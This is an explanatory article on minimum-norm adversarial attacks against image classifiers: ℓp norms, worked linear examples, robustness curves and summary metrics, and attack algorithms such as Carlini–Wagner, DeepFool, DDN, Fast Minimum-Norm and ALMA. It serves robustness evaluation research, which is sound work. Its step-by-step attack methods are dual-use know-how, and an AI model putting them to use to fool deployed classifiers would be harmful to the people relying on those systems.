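# Minimum-norm attacks and the measured robustness of adversarially trained classifiers

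## What does the smallest successful perturbation say about a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is called a perturbation, and it is usually too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs, and for every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network misclassified.

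Ordinary noise rarely has this effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for such errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail.

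Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it. For each test image, they look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. The size of that change is the image's minimum distance, and an algorithm that searches for the change is a minimum-norm attack.

Finding an error at a small distance from an image proves that a defended classifier errs close to its inputs. The error is evidence that the classifier's makers published too high a figure for its robustness only if that figure counted the same image as safe.

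### Logits, norms and the attacker's access

A classifier of this kind computes one number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define logits as the inputs to softmax, which turns them into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the logit of the right class minus the largest logit among the wrong classes. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary, and a minimum-norm attack is a search for the smallest change to an input that crosses it.

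Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with four ℓp norms. Suppose a perturbation changes four pixel values by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.05.

- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered components: 3.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.25.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length: 0.15.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.1.

A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on ℓ0 lets the attacker change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. Real attackers can also ignore these limits, for example by rotating a picture. Withstanding such tightly limited changes therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand more realistic ones, but Carlini and colleagues still defend the norms as a test bed because a model that fails against the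 limited changes will almost certainly fail against the realistic ones.

The attacker in these tests usually has white-box access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and says such attacks are studied mainly to test against worst-case adversaries. For the attacks discussed here, the important part of that knowledge is the model's weights, because the attacker can use them to compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel changes, so the attacker can use it to move the image towards the boundary.

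### Two problems for the attacker

An attacker wants a wrong answer and a small change, and these wishes conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, sort the field by how an attack resolves the conflict. A minimum-norm attack insists on the error and shrinks the change. A fixed-budget attack accepts any change up to a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and looks for the worst error within it. Write x for the image, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation:

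| | Minimum-norm problem | Fixed-budget problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen beforehand | a norm | a norm and a budget ε |
| Task | make ‖δ‖ as small as possible, provided the model gives x + δ a label other than y | make the model's loss at x + δ as large as possible, provided ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Result for one image | a distance | an error within ε, or no error found |
| Result for a test set | robust accuracy at every budget | robust accuracy at ε |

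The loss is high when the model gives the right label little weight. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. In both problems, x + δ must be a legal image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in 2013 for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, and they said that solving it exactly is hard in general. Robustness tests mostly accept any wrong label.

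With perfect solvers, the choice between the two problems would hardly matter, since an error exists within ε exactly when the minimum distance is ε or less. In practice, one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the accuracy at any budget, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. A fixed-budget attack has to start again for each new ε, although Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over budgets for each image to save some of the work.

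### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the minimum distance has a formula. Suppose an image has two pixels, x1 and x2, and the classifier's logit difference is 3x1 − x2 − 1. At the point (0.6, 0.4), the classifier is right by a margin of 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, which the attacker has to remove.

The smallest successful perturbation depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ only the larger of the two changes counts, so the attacker may as well change both pixels equally. Lowering x1 by 0.1 removes 0.3, and raising x2 by 0.1 removes the remaining 0.1. Under ℓ1 a unit of change counts the same in either pixel, and x1 has three times the weight of x2, so the attacker changes only x1. Under ℓ2 the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary.

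| Norm of the change | Divisor, from the weights (3, −1) | Minimum distance | Cheapest change | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.4 / 4 = 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.162 | 0.4 / 3.162 ≈ 0.126 | (−0.12, +0.04) | (0.48, 0.44) |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.133 | (−0.133, 0) | (0.467, 0.4) |

Each point reached lies on the boundary, where the margin is zero, and the classifier is wrong slightly past it. The smallest perturbation under ℓ0 has size 1, because changing x1 alone is enough.

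The divisor is the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation δ can change a linear score with weights w by at most ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p. Removing a margin m therefore takes a perturbation of size at least m / ‖w‖q, and the changes in the table are exactly this size. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the ℓ2 case as an orthogonal projection onto the boundary and extends it to other norms.

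With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own distance, and the smallest one counts. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the closest. A class whose logit trails by 0.4 with a divisor of 1 is 0.4 away, while a class whose logit trails by 1.0 with a divisor of 5 is only 0.2 away.

The formula also helps explain why images are so easy to attack. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 components, and changes too small to see add up when each is made in the right direction. If every weight has size 1 and the margin is a comfortable 10, the ℓ∞ distance is 10 / 3,072, or about 0.0033. That is less than one step on the 255-step brightness scale of ordinary image files.

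### Why attack results are upper bounds

Neural networks are not linear and have no such formula. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a public leaderboard of defended models, notes that computing exact robust accuracy within an ℓp budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks therefore search for a perturbation, mostly by following gradients, and can stop too early or go in the wrong direction.

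Suppose a weak attack on the two-pixel classifier darkens both pixels by the same amount. Each 0.1 of darkening removes 0.3 from the margin through x1 and adds back 0.1 through x2, so the attack must darken both pixels by 0.2, to (0.4, 0.2), to reach the boundary. It returns an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2. This proves that the minimum distance is at most 0.2, but the true minimum is 0.1. With a fixed budget of 0.15, the same attack would find nothing, and the tester would record the image as robust even though an error lies 0.1 away.

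A successful attack is thus much stronger evidence than a failed one. A misclassified image is lasting proof of an error that anyone can check, whereas a failed search may only mean that the search was bad. If d is the distance an attack returns and d* is the true minimum, then d ≥ d*. Testers who count the images that survive within ε can therefore overcount but never undercount, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no error exists within some radius, which is harder to obtain.

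It follows that on a fixed model and a fixed set of test images, the best available estimate can only fall as attacks improve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Frontiers* to reject models early. If an attack that needs little compute already gives a new model a lower estimate than an old one at every perturbation budget, and the old model was tested with an attack that needs more compute, the tester can reject the new model at once, because further attacks could only lower its estimate. A newer attack may well do worse than an older one and give a higher estimate, in which case the tester keeps the older result.

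Testers should record the smallest successful distance for each image across all attacks. Suppose one attack finds errors at distances 7 and 12 on two images, and another finds them at 10 and 6. At a budget of 8, each attack alone fails on one image, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives 7 and 6, so the robust accuracy is zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image reporting for the same reason, though they add that the single strongest attack often comes close to the combined result.

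### Adversarial training and the standard budgets

The best-known way to make a classifier more robust is to train it on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form of a min-max problem. With θ for the model's weights and L for its loss, the aim is:

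minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack from the table above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate. An attack perturbs each image in a batch to raise the loss as much as it can within ε, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack on the next batch uses the new weights.

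If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were small, no change within the budget could fool the model on those images. But the attack inside the training loop is a search, and Mądry and colleagues say one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. As evidence that it comes close, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points within the budget for each of five images from each of two datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The same kind of search is therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation. They acknowledge that an isolated one could still exist, and a different kind of search might reach different points.

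Adversarial training asks for a budget before it starts, and so does the usual test. Most published results use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand. The budgets that Croce and colleagues adopted for their leaderboards are now standard:

- CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: 8/255, or eight brightness steps on every component.
- CIFAR-10, ℓ2: 0.5.
- ImageNet, ℓ∞: 4/255.

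The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 components by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows a single component to move by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

Croce and colleagues explain that thresholds such as 8/255 come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, could find no stated reasons for the canonical values. Both can be right, because keeping the label intact only sets an upper limit on the budget, which doesn't explain why 8/255 was chosen over 6/255 or 10/255. Some limit is necessary. Carlini and colleagues observe that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture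 into a solid grey square, so no classifier could do better than guess.

Even strong models err often at these settings. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, the standard test, on 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. The best CIFAR-10 models kept 67.8% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the best ImageNet model kept 53.9% at 4/255. For the best CIFAR-10 models, roughly a third of the images are therefore either misclassified without an attack or become misclassified when each pixel value changes by at most eight brightness steps. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true share could be larger but not smaller.

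### The robustness curve

The robustness curve ρ(ε) is the share of test inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε, and robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying the whole curve so that an analysis would not depend on one choice of budget. At ε = 0, ρ equals ordinary accuracy, because an image that the model already misclassifies has distance zero. As ε grows, ρ can only fall or stay the same.

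If an attack on five images finds minimum distances of 0, 3, 7, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, the curve of accuracy against perturbation size starts at 80%, because the model misclassifies the first image without any perturbation. The curve drops to 60% at 3, 40% at 7, 20% at 9 and zero at 14. Someone who reports accuracy at a single perturbation size would publish 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 or 20% at 12/255.

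Suppose a better attack finds an error at 7.5/255 for the image whose smallest known successful perturbation was 9/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 40% to 20%, but at 4/255 and 12/255 it does not change. The model is the same at all three thresholds, and so is the modest improvement in the attack, which reduces the distance by a sixth for one image in five.

An improved attack lowers robust accuracy at budget ε only through images whose measured distance falls from above ε to ε or below, and the drop equals the share of such images. Suppose a better-tuned attack shortens every distance by 5%. At a budget of 8/255, it can flip only images whose old distance was between 8/255 and about 8.42/255. If few images lie in that range, the published robust accuracy barely changes. But if the old attack was failing badly, its distances were far too long, and a working attack can bring even images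 measured well above the budget within it.

The training method may affect how many images lie near the threshold. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models that other researchers had trained with a margin-enlarging method. On two simple datasets (handwritten digits and pictures of clothing), the slope changed at about the budget used in training. They read this as a possible sign that training had pushed the boundary only just past the threshold. If so, a slight improvement in the attack would affect such a model more than most.

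### One number instead of a curve

People want a single figure, and they have three common ones to choose from. Robust accuracy at one budget is the usual choice for fixed-budget attacks. For minimum-norm attacks it is often the median distance, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. The area under the robustness curve takes in every budget, and if the curve runs all the way down to zero, this area is simply the mean distance. Here is how they respond when an attack improves on one of the five images, with distances in 255ths:

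| Distances found | Accuracy at 4 | Accuracy at 8 | Accuracy at 12 | Median | Area (mean distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 7, 9, 14 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 7 | 6.6 |
| 9 becomes 7.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 7 | 6.3 |
| 14 becomes 8.5 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 7 | 5.5 |
| 7 becomes 5 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 5 | 6.2 |

The change from 9 to 7.5 halves accuracy at 8/255 but reduces the area by less than 5% and does not affect the median. The change from 14 to 8.5 is by far the biggest improvement in the table, but a leaderboard at 8/255 would not show it. The change from 7 to 5 affects the median and the area but not accuracy at any of the three budgets.

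Robust accuracy at a stated budget measures how often a model withstands an attacker limited to that budget, but the ranking of two models can reverse at another budget. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks from several training methods. At 1/255, the adversarially trained network had higher robust accuracy than one trained with a different robust loss (62% to 57%), but it did worse at 4/255 (32% to 43%) and 8/255 (8% to 27%). Of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences, 12 reported results for only one budget.

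The median does not require choosing a perturbation budget, but it depends only on the middle of the distribution. It is zero for any model that misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images, no matter how robust the model is on the rest. Cinà and colleagues add that papers reporting medians are hard to compare with papers reporting success rates, because neither measure translates directly into the other.

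Area reflects every image's distance, but only as an average. Scionis and colleagues, who use it themselves, warn that it does not show whether a model is robust to small changes or to large ones. Imagine one model that errs at distance 7/255 on every image, and another that misclassifies half its images without any perturbation and withstands perturbations up to 14/255 on the other half. Both have an area of 7/255. At a budget of 4/255, the first model scores 100% and the second 50%. At 8/255, the first scores zero and the second stays at 50%.

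## How do minimum-norm attacks search for the closest error?

Robust accuracy, the median and the area all depend on the distances an attack finds. Researchers have designed several families of minimum-norm attack since 2013. Nearly all follow gradients, and they differ mainly in how they find an error while keeping the perturbation small.

### Why the problem is hard

The fixed-budget problem constrains only the perturbation. An attack can take a step along the gradient and, if the perturbation is now too large, project it onto the nearest one within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual fixed-budget attack, alternates these steps and projections. The minimum-norm problem instead constrains the model's output, which must be a wrong label for x + δ. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks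 and Defenses*, point out that no simple projection can enforce this constraint. Projecting onto the set of misclassified images would require finding the nearest misclassified image, which is the minimum-norm problem itself.

The predicted label also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because it stays the same as the pixels change and then jumps. This gradient gives an attack no direction to follow, so attacks replace the label with the margin or a similar quantity that changes gradually.

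Even then, the set of successful perturbations may not be convex, in which case methods that are sure to find the minimum of a convex problem lose their guarantee. Suppose, ignoring pixel limits, that an attacker can change two components of an image by u and v, and that the margin is then 1 − u − v². The perturbations (0.5, 0.707) and (0.5, −0.707) both reach the boundary, but the one halfway between them, (0.5, 0), leaves a margin of 0.5, so it fails.

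Those two boundary points are also the closest ones, at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.87. An attack that starts at the original image won't find them by following the gradient, because the gradient at that image has no component along v. It arrives instead at (1, 0), which lies between the two points at a distance of 1, and the gradient has no component along v there either.

Real networks have thousands of components and far more complicated boundaries. Croce and Hein (2020) conclude in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that no single attack can be best everywhere, because the problem is non-convex.

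### Penalty methods

The oldest approach, from Szegedy and colleagues, minimises the sum of c·‖δ‖² and a loss that is small when the model gives a chosen wrong label. The attack is named after L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimiser they used, and it repeats the whole optimisation for different values of c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it at more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.1 seconds for their own attack.

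Carlini and Wagner kept the idea but changed most of the parts. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

When any wrong label counts as success, f equals the margin while the model classifies the input correctly, and zero once the model is wrong. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack expresses it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and lets the optimiser change w freely.

The result then depends on c. Take the two-pixel linear classifier with weights (3, −1) and a margin of 0.4. If the attack moves a distance t straight towards the boundary, the sum is t² + c(0.4 − 3.162t), which is smallest at t = 1.581c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops halfway to the boundary, where the classifier is still right. It reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.08. For a linear classifier with margin m and weights w, this threshold is 2m / ‖w‖², so the c an attack needs depends on the image's margin and on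 how steeply that margin falls.

So no single c suits every image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits, the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

Setting c too high does no harm on a linear classifier, but on a network it makes the first steps move toward an error regardless of distance, and the attack ends too far from the original image. In Carlini and Wagner's test on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that still yields an error. For 70% of images, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and for 98% it was within 30%.

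Other norms need more work. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest component, so if two components are 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent lowers the larger and may raise the smaller. The next step may do the reverse, and the attack can oscillate without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with the total amount by which components exceed a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all components are below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run they freeze the pixel that contributes least to the error, until the attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

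The search over c takes a lot of computation, and longer runs may not improve the result. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) tried nine values of c with up to 1,000 steps each on three CIFAR-10 models. The attack needed about 8,000 forward passes (computations of the model's output) per image. The typical median distance was 0.40, and using ten times as many steps did not change it.

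On one defended digit classifier, the attack found errors for only 3% of images. Rony and colleagues' newer attack found one for every image, so the earlier attack's failures were not evidence of robustness.

### Boundary methods

A second family of attacks works directly with the decision boundary. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point. It uses the formula for linear classifiers to compute the distance to each wrong class, moves to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. The points often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% at the end.

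On the margin 1 − u − v², DeepFool jumps to (1, 0) and returns a distance of 1.02, about 18% more than the true minimum. Its inventors say the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Croce and Hein explain that it tends to go too far on real networks because each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current point, and nothing draws the search back towards the original image. DeepFool also stops at the first error it finds, whereas a better attack would start to refine it.

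Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, begin from the other side. Their attack, usually called Brendel–Bethge, proceeds as follows:

1. Take an image that the model already gives another label. In their experiments, this is the closest such image in the dataset.
2. Search the straight line between it and the original for the boundary, halving the interval up to ten times.
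3. Estimate the local direction of the boundary from the gradient of the margin.
4. Among all short steps that stay on this estimated boundary and keep the pixels legal, choose the one that ends closest to the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The limit on step length is called the trust region. It is needed because the linear estimate of the boundary is accurate only near the current point.

In the curved example, (0, 1) lies on the boundary at a distance of 1. An attack that starts there and moves along the boundary reaches (0.5, 0.707), which DeepFool misses. Brendel and colleagues also argue that gradients are most likely to be informative near the boundary. This helps against gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

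Brendel and colleagues tuned each attack extensively and found that the choice of attack greatly changed the measured distance on one adversarially trained model but hardly changed it on another. On a digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, the Brendel attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On the same group's CIFAR-10 model, the distances were 0.72 and 0.75. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model was 57.0% under the Brendel attack and 57.1% under PGD.

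The starting image determines which part of the boundary the attack explores, and a bad one can lead it to a local minimum. Each step also requires solving a small optimisation problem. Pintor and colleagues timed the ℓ∞ version at 61 milliseconds per forward pass on the same CIFAR-10 model, compared with 25 milliseconds for their own attack.

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack improves on DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it estimates the boundary linearly and picks the nearest wrong class, but it then projects both the current point and the original image onto that estimate. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. If the current point lies 0.005 from the estimated boundary and the original lies 0.095 from it, the original's projection gets a weight of 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.095) = 0.05. The attack caps this weight, for example at 0.1, because the linear estimate comes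 from the current point and is less reliable further away.

DeepFool projects the point onto the estimated boundary and then clips the pixels to their legal range, which can move the point off the boundary. Croce and Hein's attack includes the pixel limits in the projection itself. Whenever it finds an error, it records the distance, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image, and continues from there. At the end, it uses three more forward passes to look for a closer error on the straight line between the best one and the original.

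The attack has no step size to set, and multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change its result. But it computes a gradient for every class at each step, so 100 steps on a ten-class problem take about 1,000 backward passes, the computations that produce gradients. This is impractical for ImageNet's thousand classes, so testers run a version that targets one class at a time.

Fast Adaptive Boundary would also stop at (1, 0) in the curved example if it started from the original image. The estimated boundary there is the line u = 1, and both projections land on the same point. Croce and Hein therefore allow restarts from random points half as far from the original image as the closest error found so far.

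### Projection with a moving radius

PGD needs a preset budget, which a minimum-norm attack doesn't have. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, adjusts the perturbation radius during the run instead. Each iteration takes a gradient step of fixed length to find a better direction. The attack multiplies the radius by 1 − γ if the current image is misclassified and by 1 + γ if it isn't. It then rescales the perturbation to exactly that ℓ2 length and clips the pixels. DDN needs no constant c, because whether the radius shrinks or grows depends only on the model's label.

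On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under 10 minutes and found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner, which took over 35 hours. But DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor and colleagues explain that forcing every perturbation to the full radius works badly under other norms, especially sparse ones, because it stops the attack from exploring nearby points.

Their own attack, Fast Minimum-Norm, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It starts with δ = 0 and no known error. In each iteration it does the following:

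1. Compute the margin and its gradient g at the current point.
2. If the model is still right and the attack has never found an error, estimate the distance to the boundary and set the radius to ε = ‖δ‖p + margin / ‖g‖q. The second term is the linear formula from the previous section, with ‖·‖q as the dual norm.
3. If the model is right but the attack has found an error before, the radius is probably only slightly too small. Multiply it by 1 + γ.
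4. If the model is wrong, save δ if it is the smallest successful perturbation so far. Then multiply the radius by 1 − γ, or set it to the size of the best saved perturbation if that is smaller.
5. Move δ in the direction that lowers the margin. The attack divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length first, so the step size α alone sets how far it moves, however steep or flat the model is at that point.
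6. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε. Under ℓ∞ this cuts every component to between −ε and ε. Under ℓ2 it shortens δ if it is too long, and under ℓ0 it keeps only the ε largest components.
7. Clip the pixels of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

After the last iteration, the attack returns the best saved perturbation rather than the current one, because the current point keeps crossing the boundary and may be on the wrong side when the run ends.

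Both γ and α shrink along a cosine curve:

γk = γK + ½(γ0 − γK)(1 + cos(πk/K))

where k is the current iteration and K the total. With γ0 = 0.05, γK = 0.0001 and 1,000 iterations, γ is about 0.025 halfway through, 0.007 after 750 iterations and 0.001 after 900. The early changes to the radius are coarse, and the late ones are fine.

To see the radius at work, suppose the true ℓ∞ distance is 10/255, the radius starts at 12/255, and γ stays at 0.05.

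| Radius (in 255ths) | Error found? | Next radius |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 |
| 11.4 | yes | 11.4 × 0.95 = 10.83 |
| 10.83 | yes | 10.83 × 0.95 = 10.29 |
| 10.29 | yes | 10.29 × 0.95 = 9.77 |
| 9.77 | no | 9.77 × 1.05 = 10.26 |
| 10.26 | yes | 10.26 × 0.95 = 9.75 |

The radius now alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease and one increase together multiply it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radius falls by a quarter of a percent with each pair. After eleven pairs, it has fallen from 10.29 to 10.01.

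This trace assumes that the inner step always finds an error when one exists within the radius. The attack takes only one gradient step per radius, so it can easily miss one. If it missed at 10.83, the radius would grow to 11.37 and the attack would try again. If it never found an error closer than 11.4, it would return 11.4, which is 14% farther than the closest error.

A miss can happen even on the two-pixel linear classifier, where the estimate in step 2 gives the exact ℓ∞ distance, 0.1. A gradient step with α = 0.2 changes the pixels by (−0.190, +0.063), and projection cuts this to (−0.1, +0.063). The margin is still 0.037, because the second pixel hasn't moved far enough. The attack sets a new radius of 0.109, steps again and reaches (−0.109, +0.109), which causes an error. The radius starts to shrink towards 0.1 only after this error.

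Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 forward passes, choosing the best settings for each image separately. Although the five ℓ2 attacks search quite differently, their median distances on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues were within about 10% of one another: 0.61 for Fast Minimum-Norm, 0.63 for Brendel–Bethge, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for Fast Adaptive Boundary and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. Under ℓ∞, the three attacks they tested gave medians of 0.032 or 0.033.

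On two defended digit classifiers, Fast Minimum-Norm did slightly worse than Brendel–Bethge under ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues suspect the cause is noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which would mislead the first steps of an attack that starts there. Fast Minimum-Norm can instead start from an image with another label, after the same ten-step search for the boundary that Brendel–Bethge uses.

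### Changing the penalty weight during the run

Unlike projection, penalty methods work for any differentiable measure of distance, including measures designed to match human perception. Their main drawback is the computation needed to restart the optimisation for every value of the weight c. The next family of attacks updates c at every step instead.

Rony, Granger and colleagues do so in ALMA, which stands for Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks. A Lagrangian is the quantity to be minimised plus a weighted constraint, and the weight is called a multiplier. ALMA minimises

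distance + P(y, ρ, μ)

where y is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, μ is the multiplier, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty P rises when the model is right. After each step, ALMA computes the slope of P at the current y and moves μ towards it.

Suppose μ and ρ are both 1. In a long run, ALMA updates the multiplier by setting μ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the slope. If the model is right with y = 0.5, the slope is 2.125, so μ rises to 1.11 and the next step puts more weight on causing an error. If the model is wrong with y = −0.5, the slope is 0.44, so μ falls to 0.94 and the next step puts more weight on shrinking the perturbation.

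The averaging is necessary because the raw multiplier is unstable. On one digit, Rony and colleagues saw it spike repeatedly, and the attack returned an ℓ2 distance of 2.13, compared with 1.71 with averaging. ALMA also checks its progress every ten steps and raises ρ by 20% if it has found no error so far and y has fallen by less than 5% since the last check. The step size stays constant until the first error and then decays to a hundredth of its starting value.

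With 1,000 steps on three CIFAR-10 models, ALMA found an error for every image and reached a typical median ℓ2 distance of 0.38, slightly better than Carlini–Wagner with about an eighth of the computation. It did less well under ℓ1 on ImageNet, where its median distance was 12.1 against 7.6 for Fast Minimum-Norm, although it succeeded on every image and Fast Minimum-Norm on only about 94%. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that raising ρ helps the attack find an error but makes the perturbation larger.

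Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same kind of search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to lower the Lagrangian, and the other changes the weight to raise it, which penalises the first player while the model still classifies the input correctly. Their attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, updates the perturbation and the weight at the same time.

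The attack is called "proximal" because of how it handles norms with corners or jumps, where ordinary gradients fail. After each gradient step on the loss, it makes a separate correction that reduces the norm exactly. Under ℓ1, this correction shrinks every component of the perturbation by a fixed amount and sets components smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.02, changes of 0.10, −0.03 and 0.01 become 0.08, −0.01 and 0.

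In Matyasko and Chau's experiments, the attack outperformed the best earlier attacks under all four norms, on both undefended and adversarially trained models. It may still end with a poor set of components under ℓ0, where the standard correction either leaves a component unchanged or sets it to zero. Scionis and colleagues used the attack with a smoother correction to get sparser perturbations.

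### Counting altered components

The ℓ0 norm is the hardest for gradient methods because it counts how many input values change, regardless of how much each one changes. Reducing a change from 0.1 to 0.001 leaves the count the same, so the norm's gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

*σ-zero* (2024) introduces an attack of the same name that minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed components. One simple approximation counts each component as δ² / (δ² + σ), where δ is the change to that component and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as zero. Because the approximation is smooth, the attack can follow its slope, which pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones.

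σ-zero combines this with a projection that removes small components and adapts during the run to balance the error against sparsity. In tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it beat competing sparse attacks on success rate, perturbation size and efficiency, without lengthy tuning. Scionis and colleagues later built a combination of ℓ0 attacks by repeatedly giving passes through the model to whichever attack improved the result most per pass. σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 passes.

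The approximation δ² / (δ² + σ) is flat at zero, so once a component reaches zero, only the loss can make it nonzero again. An attack that drops a pixel early may never recover it, even if the sparsest solution includes that pixel.

### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack

A tester who already has a good fixed-budget attack can also use it to find distances, with the binary search over budgets that Carlini and colleagues suggest. Suppose the true distance is again 10/255 and the search begins with the interval from 0 to 30, in units of 1/255. The tester runs the full attack at 15, finds an error, and rules out larger distances. The attack then fails at 7.5, succeeds at 11.25, fails at 9.38, succeeds at 10.31, fails at 9.84 and succeeds at 10.08. After seven full runs, the tester can place the distance between 9.84 and 10.08, provided the attack failed only when there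 was no error within the budget.

A single false failure makes the search overestimate the distance to the closest error. If the attack missed the error at 11.25, the search would discard everything below 11.25 and could never return a smaller distance. Fast Minimum-Norm, by contrast, would try smaller radii again later in the run.

Rony, Granger and colleagues ran the binary search with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 5,300 forward passes per image and reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.38. ALMA reached the same distance with 1,000. On ImageNet, the search did slightly better than ALMA (0.34 against 0.35) but used six times as many passes. Repeated fixed-budget runs can therefore match or beat a purpose-built minimum-norm attack, but they need many more forward passes.

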